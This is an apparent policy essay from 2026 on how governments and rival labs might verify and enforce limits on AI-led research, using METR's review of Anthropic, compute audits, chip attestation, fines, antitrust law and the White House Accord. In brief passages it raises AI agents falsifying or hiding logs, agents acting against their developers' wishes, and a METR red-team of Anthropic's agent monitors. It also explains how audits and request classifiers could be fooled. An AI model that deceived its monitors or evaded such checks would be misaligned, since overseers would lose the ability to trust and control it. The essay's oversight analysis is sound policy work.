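Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered its models up to 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company used the report to reveal a model more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that a reporting gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier now seems long. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

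METR reviewed it and disagreed with the company about the threshold. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The day after the review came out, Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the evidence, the company had crossed it.

Zinner reports that Anthropic then said in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold but was uncertain. In the filing the next day, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold. As Zinner says, both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company.

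The threshold's wording causes much of the confusion. It refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. It also counts what the company expects, and outsiders can't examine the forecasts behind those expectations.

The measurement is also too imprecise. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If other estimates had proportionally similar intervals, an evaluator could be confident that a lab was below a limit of 2 only if its estimate was below about 1.4, and above the limit only if its estimate was over about 2.5. A lab with an estimate in between could dispute the result. Rivals who wanted to use such a limit would have to agree in advance on a single index, an earlier period for comparison, and whether an inconclusive result counts as over the limit.

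### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator can examine the figures before a lab turns them into a public report. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to tools and systems similar to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their assessments without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions, which is a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic held in the spring.

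Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or take funding from it, and that its staff can tell them about anything except user data, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic has also approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face. It plans three tiers of evaluator with different levels of access, and some evaluators will need its permission to publish.

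Evaluators could check a limit on automated research by comparing the lab's declared figures with its internal logs, then asking researchers whether the figures match how they work. Talking to the person who runs a job might expose a false label that an audit of documents would miss.

The arrangement has several weak points:

- Six people can't follow everything at a large company, so they depend on staff to point them to what matters.
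- The exception for architecture may cover some of the changes that make research faster.
- Agents might falsify or hide the logs. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March. METR has since argued that labs should protect such monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.
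- An evaluator that works inside several rival labs knows secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Dependence on the labs' money is less of a problem for METR, at least for now. It takes no payment from them, and it secured commitments of about $71 million from other funders in the six months to August.

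### What Anthropic redacted and why

METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration shows that a lab already has most of the information a checker would want, including its spending on AI agents and internal documents on research that AI did by itself, as thezvi reports. The study was separate from the October arrangement.

The public saw much less of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and state its main conclusions freely.

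Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were commercial secrecy and the fear of helping other labs go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and says the company is still weighing the decision.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Because the evidence is hidden, outsiders can't examine it, compare it with other sources and reach their own view. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae reports. thezvi thinks METR is hinting that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, but outsiders can't confirm that either.

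Redaction was much less of a problem in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A lab can often describe a safety failure without helping a competitor, but evidence about speed may be the method a competitor would like to copy.

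There are partial remedies. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs share sensitive measures only with auditors or certain government officials. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A second evaluator could also study the same evidence and publish its own conclusion, so the public would not depend on one group's judgement.

The redactions would do less harm if the aim were only to check a limit. METR was trying to explain why Anthropic had sped up, which is hard to do without describing how Anthropic's research works. A rival checking whether Anthropic is keeping an agreement needs only a yes or no, or at most a few totals. But the rival would have to trust whoever supplied the answer, and Anthropic's redactions leave it little evidence for that trust.

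### Why code is harder to watch than a training run

A large training run is hard to hide. A run on 100,000 chips, each drawing about a kilowatt including cooling, needs about 100 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. Chip orders, power contracts and satellite photographs can reveal a site of that size, and the run may occupy it for weeks.

A change to code may be only a few lines long, and someone can write it on a laptop or remember the idea and take it to another company. Within the lab it is one of thousands of changes, and even an expert who reads it may not be able to tell whether it will matter. The agents that outperformed two human researchers in Anthropic's April experiment used about $18,000 of compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench by changing its scaffold, without training a model.

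Research agents are also easier to spread across sites than a training run. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so a lab normally packs them closely together. Agents can work separately in many places, and their work can be mixed in with customers' requests. Outsiders still have a better chance of monitoring the compute used to write and test the code than the code itself.

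### Records of compute use

A data centre's scheduling software logs which account ran a job, on which chips and for how long. An auditor can start by checking that the hours a lab declares for training, experiments, research agents, customers and idle time add up to its total, which is 2.4 million chip-hours a day for a lab with 100,000 chips. Electricity meters provide a rough independent check, as do the cloud provider's records if the lab rents its chips.

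The auditor then opens a random sample of jobs to check whether their labels are correct. If 2% of jobs carry a false label, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The auditor also has to recognise it, so if half of the false labels are convincing enough to fool the auditor, the chance of catching one drops to about 78%.

The weakest point of such an audit is compute that the auditor doesn't know about. A lab could rent chips through a partner or ask a contractor to run its agents, and its own records would still add up.

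Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of compute use and of AI's role in important research decisions, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets and show the general trend, but labs couldn't tell from them whether each rival was complying. If two of three equal labs halved their use of research agents and the third doubled its use, the total would not change.

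### Chips that attest what they run

Hardware attestation could give outsiders evidence that a lab is holding back, without exposing the lab's methods. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of each program it loads, and an outsider can compare that fingerprint with a list of approved programs. Some AI chips already offer this to cloud customers who want to know that nobody has tampered with their software.

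For training runs, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold. An inspector could later check whether the snapshots fit the lab's account of its training. This works much less well for research agents, because their weights stay the same while they work, so a snapshot would identify the model but not its task.

To identify what the agents were working on, the attested program would have to read their requests and sort them into research and other work. It would send out only the totals, so the outsider would learn how much automated research the lab did without seeing any of it. This would avoid much of the trouble over redactions. But the program would sometimes misclassify requests, and a lab could learn to phrase its requests to cause such errors.

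Attestation is also physically vulnerable, because the lab keeps the chips in its own building and researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors they could tamper with. Older chips may not support it. As with signed builds, research code changes too often for attestation to work well, so it is better suited to the stable software that runs the agents. It is a promising way to support a limit in a few years, but labs could not rely on it alone today.

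### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that no log records, for example that a project labelled as safety research is really meant to make the next model more capable. Their report is usually a lead for an evaluator to follow up, not proof. The October arrangement at Anthropic helps because staff who are free to talk to METR don't have to go to the press.

Employees have strong reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements, loyalty to colleagues and shares that might lose value. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it might not protect someone who reports that a lab broke a promise about the pace of its research.

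Automation could also reduce the number of witnesses. Chan and colleagues warn that labs may need far fewer human researchers, which would leave decisions to a few people. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If five know, it is less than 10%. Whistleblowing would then become less reliable as labs let AI systems rewrite more of their own code.

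### Inspection between states

The third step in Amodei's plan, an agreement with authoritarian governments, would need checks that rival states accept. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on American labs, and the US government would be just as wary of a Chinese group's report on Chinese labs. Each side would probably want its own inspectors, or at least equipment that both sides had examined.

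Nuclear inspections are a partial model for checking AI labs. Nuclear inspectors measure stocks of nuclear material, seal containers and look for anything missing. AI inspectors could count advanced chips in a similar way, because only a few companies make them, and could then read the electricity meters and check the chips' attestations. But a state can copy code and weights without anything going missing.

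Small gaps in the count could also matter a lot. If a state had two million advanced chips and hid 5% of them, it would have 100,000 chips outside the agreement, as many as in the training run described above. It could run many research agents on them, spread across many buildings. Satellites and spies might find some of the sites, but the agents would be harder to find than a single training run.

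The host would also object, because an inspector who could tell research agents from other work might see military projects or learn enough about the research to help a rival catch up. Anthropic makes its redactions for the same reason, but the stakes here are larger because they include national security as well as profits. States might find it easier to agree on inspections that covered only large training runs, but each would then remain free to automate the research it did between runs.

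## What could make a limit binding on every lab

Catching a lab that breaks a limit achieves little unless the penalty outweighs what the lab gained. The fines in today's AI laws are far too small to do that. Barring a company's models from the market is a much stronger penalty, but governments have so far used that power to control what labs sell, not how they do research.

### When a fine is large enough

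A fine deters a lab that cares only about profit if

p × F > G.

Here p is the probability that a regulator catches the lab and makes it pay, F is the fine, and G is what the lab gains by breaking the limit.

The European Union's AI Act has some of the largest fines that a frontier lab can face under an AI-specific law. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's sales in late July were running at more than $65 billion a year. A fine of 3% of that would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days' sales. The actual maximum is lower because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when the company was much smaller.

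A lab could gain far more than the fine by breaking the limit. In September, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. If a lab worth $1 trillion has a 50% chance of paying the fine, its expected loss is $975 million. Breaking the limit then pays if it raises the company's value by more than about 0.1%.

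Suppose the lab could raise its value by 5%, or $50 billion, by secretly letting AI systems run its research. If the chance of being fined were still 50%, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to deter the lab, which is more than 50 times the Act's maximum and about a year and a half of the lab's sales.

The probability p also depends on whether a government is willing to punish a breach it discovers. Martin reports that AI stocks fell after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown in September, and that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year. A government might hesitate to punish a company if doing so could hurt the whole economy. If regulators detect half of all breaches and impose the full fine in 40% of those cases, p is only 20%, and the fine must be five times the gain.

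### Losing a market

The formula assumes that a lab keeps its gain even if it has to pay. A regulator could also order the lab to withdraw or delete the model that it built in breach of the limit. The lab then profits only if it escapes detection, so the condition becomes

p × F > (1 − p) × G.

With a 90% chance of detection, a fine of $1.95 billion would deter a lab from breaking the limit for any gain up to about $17.6 billion if a lab that was caught also lost the gain, but only up to about $1.8 billion if it kept the gain. In practice the lab would keep part of it, because its researchers would remember what they learned.

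Market access matters even more. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Suppose Europe accounts for a fifth of a trillion-dollar lab's value. Permanent exclusion would cost the lab $200 billion, so a chance of exclusion above 25% would outweigh the $50 billion gain from breaking the limit. The Commission's existing power is narrower than this, because it applies to particular models and a lab could go on selling others. European customers would also lose a product they rely on, which makes the threat less believable.

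The United States has already used a similar power, and it worked faster than any existing fine could have. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to improve security before they became available.

Both powers apply to sales, so a lab that cannot sell a model may still use it for research. To limit AI R&D automation, a government would have to make market access depend on how the developer built the model as well as on what the model can do.

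Penalties also have to stay in force after every lab has started to comply because, as Gan points out, a lab that secretly went faster than a shared rule allowed would still improve its odds of winning.

### Agreements between labs and antitrust law

The labs could try to bind themselves without a government by signing a contract that limits AI-led research and makes any lab that breaks the limit pay the others. In the United States, such a contract would run a serious risk of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a contract between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. If a court found the contract illegal, it would also refuse to enforce the penalty.

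The issue reached a court within a week of Dario Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they allege an agreement to slow down and want an injunction and triple damages. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and build their case from what executives said in public:

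- Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government.
- Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one.
- The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's question about legality as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter in which AI employees asked governments for help in slowing down. The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, but they do object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and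 Google made illegal deal*).

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by an American engineers' society that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies cannot justify an agreement not to compete by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

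The suit still has obvious weaknesses. Several executives agreed with an essay, but that is thin evidence of a deal on speed. Altman's reply, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, was about safety requirements and public confidence. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got worse products, even though the labs kept releasing new models all autumn.

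Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from working together, whether or not their fears are justified. A lab could owe much more for slowing down with its rivals than for breaking its own published safety plan. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers paid $240 a year and a jury decided that a slowdown had cost them 5% of that value, triple damages would come to $360 million. California's maximum fine for a lab that breaks its safety plan is $1 million per violation.

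The lawsuit also makes trust harder to build. In an assurance game, each lab needs to hear that the others are willing to hold back, but a plaintiff would quote a clear public statement of that willingness.

The antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Felstead's list includes joint safety tests, sharing incident reports, pooling compute for safety work, and an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause carries the most risk because it comes closest to a restriction on output. Gan notes that, under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. That helps labs that want to test models together, but it is much less clear that the Act would cover labs that agreed to do less research.

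Felstead wants Congress to create legal protection modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, and wants regulators to issue clearer guidance. Guidance alone would leave a gap, because an agency's promise not to sue does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act might fill that gap, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The labs can also lobby together for a law that limits them all, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to government.

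A friendly administration doesn't remove the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, told antitrust enforcers in March to be cautious about intervening in AI because competition was working well. He called it a blessing that there were at least five frontier labs and that one overtook another on some benchmark every week. An official with that view may leave the labs alone, but has little reason to help them slow down.

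### The White House Accord

The Accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September avoids the antitrust problem by leaving out any limit on speed. Its signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
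- give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

None of this restricts AI R&D automation. A lab could hand all its research to AI systems and still keep every promise, provided it monitored those systems. The Accord might help indirectly if auditors found that AI-written changes had become more than the lab's controls could handle, but the lab could respond by improving its controls and continuing to automate.

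The accord also covers few companies and binds them only loosely. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese lab are absent. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and it sets no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, so the six companies could each pass a quite different audit.

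A lab that breaks the promise might still face a lawsuit. American regulators can sue a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue one that misleads them. Shareholder lawsuits matter more to Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. But a plaintiff needs a specific false statement, and a promise of "robust internal controls" is hard to prove false. A promise such as "no AI system will start a training run without a named person's approval" would be easier to test in court.

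The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Such a law would bind companies that did not take part and could add fines, but it would still leave the pace of research to each lab. A second document signed the same day could matter more for a future limit, because any law that restricts superintelligent systems will need to define them. Business Standard reports that Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days.

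### Laws on the books

The main statutes require developers to manage risks, but none caps how much research AI may do. The last column of the table shows how long a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in the amount of each law's largest fine.

| Law | Duties closest to AI-led research | Whom it binds | Largest fine | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | About 11 days |
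| California (2025) | Publish and follow a safety plan that also covers risks from internal use | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | About 8 and 24 minutes |

The EU AI Act has the most force. As Felstead notes, its duties to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents raise the minimum standard for every developer at once, which a voluntary scheme cannot do. The Act's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A lab that used an unreleased model only to improve its successor could argue that the Act did not yet apply, although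 it would have to assess the successor's risks before selling it in Europe.

California's fines are trivial, but its law could support a limit because it requires large developers to comply with the safety plans they publish. If a lab wrote into its plan that AI systems may not choose the aims of research, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise. The law would prevent the lab from quietly breaking the promise, but the lab could still withdraw it by publishing a revised plan and the reasons for the change. Anthropic dropped its old promise to stop training in much the same way, by rewriting its policy.

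Illinois legislators have taken up frontier AI too, but the federal government is trying to stop states from making such rules. A December 2025 executive order tried to block them after Congress had failed to do so through legislation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). The following March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome (Crowell & Moring, *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so labs still have to comply with state laws. But a lab planning several years ahead may reasonably doubt that those laws will last, and that doubt weakens them now.

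A federal law could replace weak state rules with a strong common one, or abolish them without replacing them. The federal measures of 2026 have mostly been voluntary. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports on an order that lets companies show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. By then a lab may have been using the model in its own research for months. In August the White House also declined to publish its framework for evaluating models, so labs can't use the framework to assure one another that they are all bound by it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish baffling, and Fortune quotes his complaint about "secret, voluntary rules".

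### Licences and caps on risk

Under a licensing system, the government forbids the activity until a lab shows that it meets the conditions, instead of waiting for a breach and then suing. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman suggested a similar system, in which an agency would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Losing a licence can cost a lab far more than a fine. If a suspension stopped a lab with annual sales of $65 billion from operating for 30 days, it would lose about $5.3 billion in sales, nearly three times the largest fine under the AI Act.

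Most proposals tie licences to compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas. They usually require a licence for any training run above a certain size. This would do little to limit AI-led research, much of which consists of small experiments and code changes. A licence for operating a large data centre would cover this research better. Its conditions could include a cap on the compute used by research agents, or a waiting period before a new model can be used in the research. These conditions would apply to anyone who used a large site, including cloud companies and start-ups that rent from them.

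The same chips serve customers, train models and run research agents, so a regulator that suspended a whole data centre over a breach would also cut off hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with it. The regulator could suspend only research, but would then depend on software to distinguish research from other work.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, proposes limiting risk directly. As Gan describes the proposal, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would cap it. The group judged that this safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

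A risk cap would be better than a limit on AI's share of the work at giving labs a reason to compete on safety, because a lab with excellent monitoring could automate more of its research than a careless one could. The cap would restrict AI R&D automation only as far as assessors believed the automation added risk.

A cap on each lab's yearly risk would depend on an estimate nobody knows how to make accurately. If one assessor puts a lab's risk at 0.2% and another puts it at 5%, a lab under a 1% cap will hire the first. The government would have to choose the assessors, or at least stop labs from picking the most lenient one. It would also need to track the industry's total risk, because a fixed cap per company allows more danger as companies enter the field. Three labs that each run an independent 1% risk add up to about 3%, and ten such labs to nearly 10%. A cap on the industry's total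 risk would avoid this, but the government would then have to divide the allowance, and every lab would lobby for a larger share.

### A US–China agreement or a moratorium

A national law would not bind foreign labs, which is the usual argument against passing one. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. An agreement between them to limit it would not bind any lab by itself, because each government would have to pass and enforce its own rules. If one government cheated, no higher court could fine it, and the other could respond only by withholding chips, restricting trade or abandoning the limit too.

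The best-known proposal for a wider ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe.

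Like OpenAI's proposed threshold, a ban of this kind would limit the result of AI R&D automation rather than the practice itself. A treaty aimed at self-modification would need a second rule, such as a mandatory wait between model generations.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues accept that a country in such a position may prefer to race. But they argue that expert warnings and opinion polls show that fear of losing control is spreading, which makes a joint ban more stable in their model. In the model, moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be confident of winning. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. The polls they cite are mostly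 American and give little evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He compares AI with past arms control on eight points and concludes that coordinating on AI is harder than it was on nuclear weapons. He argues that AI's civilian and military uses are inseparable, compliance is hard to verify, and the same technology brings wealth as well as military power. He also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons.

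Some of this comparison goes too far. Dasdan counts low barriers to entry as an obstacle, but the barriers are very high at the leading edge of AI, which requires huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. Countries already at war also have far less reason to hold back than countries trying to avoid war. His point about economic value is harder to answer, because a country that limits AI research may give up growth, while giving up a type of weapon loses it little income.

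China would also want a say in the terms. Tom's Hardware reports that the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the American labs' September proposals as a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Since Amodei's plan aims partly to preserve the American lead, China has reason to suspect that "pacing" would keep it behind. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips or better models.

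### Giving rivals the same models

A different type of rule would let labs automate their research but remove much of the reward for doing so. Under a proposal called internal model transparency, any lab that uses a new model internally would have to let researchers at rival labs use it too, over the internet and without access to the weights.

A better coding model helps a lab with everything else. Suppose Anthropic leads in coding and Google DeepMind in science. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind could use the same coding model, it could combine that model with its better scientific data and stay ahead. With such access, each lab would have less reason to spend heavily on AI that does AI research, and more reason to wait for someone else to build it. At present labs guard this advantage. In August 2025, shortly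 before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

Under the rule, rivals' safety teams could also find faults that a model's maker had missed, as they might have with the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack. And it would be harder for one company to end up alone with the most powerful system.

The rule could still speed up AI progress overall, at least for a while. Suppose the leader's internal model doubles its research speed and a follower's weaker model raises its speed by half, for a total of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If both use the better model, the total rises to 4. The rule would then slow the field only if the lost reward made the labs cut their research by more than one eighth. Gan's result that full publication removes the race depends on the assumption that labs respond in this way. In Burtsev's simulations, which hold research effort fixed,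 sharing speeds everyone up. How strongly real labs would respond is unknown. Coding models also earn a lot from customers, so a lab would have good reason to improve them even if its rivals could use them.

A legislature could reduce the danger by combining the two approaches. It could bar every lab from using a new model for capabilities research until a waiting period had passed, and require that all labs then get access on the same day. Sharing would then not let any lab start sooner. The leader would lose its advantage and could not make up for it by starting early.

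A lab required to give rivals access to its model might serve them a weaker version, charge an absurd price or allow too few requests to be useful. It could also hide the model, although regulators would find it easier to check whether a service exists than to follow everything a lab does with its compute. Rivals could also use their access to distil the model, which would spread dangerous abilities further. If the rule covered only American labs, Chinese labs could keep automating in private. They might accept an international version, because followers gain the most from access to the leader's models.

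The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan goes further. It includes "total research transparency", under which labs would immediately publish every improvement in their algorithms. This would remove more of the reward, because rivals would get the methods as well as the finished model. It would also be far harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to know about every idea a lab had not disclosed. The plan therefore relies on an international agreement that also governs data centres and training.

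### Moving abroad

A lab could try to escape a strict national law by moving to another country, or by running its research agents there. Moving the whole company is hard because large data centres take a long time to build and need a lot of power, the best chips are subject to American export controls, and many researchers would not want to emigrate. Running the agents abroad is much easier, because staff can stay at home and rent the chips.

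A government can regulate labs that sell in its market even if they do their research elsewhere. The EU already calculates its fines from worldwide turnover, and a country with a large market could bar any model whose developer did not open its foreign research to inspection. This would work on a company that needs American or European customers, but not on a lab that sells mainly in China or one fully funded by its government.

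### Secret projects

Secrecy limits how well any fine can deter a breach, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a breach would raise a company's value by 5%, even a fine that took the entire company would deter the breach only if the chance of getting caught was above about 5%. If the breach would double the company's value, the chance would have to be above 50%.

Governments can raise the chance of detecting breaches by paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, an employee who exposed a breach that led to a $1.95 billion fine would receive at least $195 million, which could exceed the value of the employee's shares. Criminal penalties for executives would also help, because executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

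None of this applies to projects that a government runs in secret. The EU's law exempts systems built only for military purposes, and other countries would probably insist on the same exception. Only an agreement between states could cover such projects, and each state would have to accept some risk that another was hiding one.

### Closing the club

Critics who fear that rules would protect the leading labs are right that compliance burdens small companies most. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03% of revenue at a lab with sales of $65 billion, but 4% at one with sales of $500 million. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting smaller developers, as California does, or by having the government pay for the audits. A small company that trained a frontier model would still have to obey the limit, because a breach there would be just as dangerous.

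The form of a limit also affects which labs it favours. A cap on compute for research agents would restrict the largest labs most, while a requirement to share internal models would help their competitors. A licence that took years to obtain would protect incumbents even if its conditions were sensible.

How companies and officials have drafted rules so far makes the suspicion worse. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and no company outside the group has a seat. The lawyer leading the antitrust suit complains about "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. A legislature or agency that published its drafts and heard from smaller developers, customers and independent researchers could set the same limit with less risk of favouring the leaders. But it would take longer, and the labs' systems would keep improving in the meantime.
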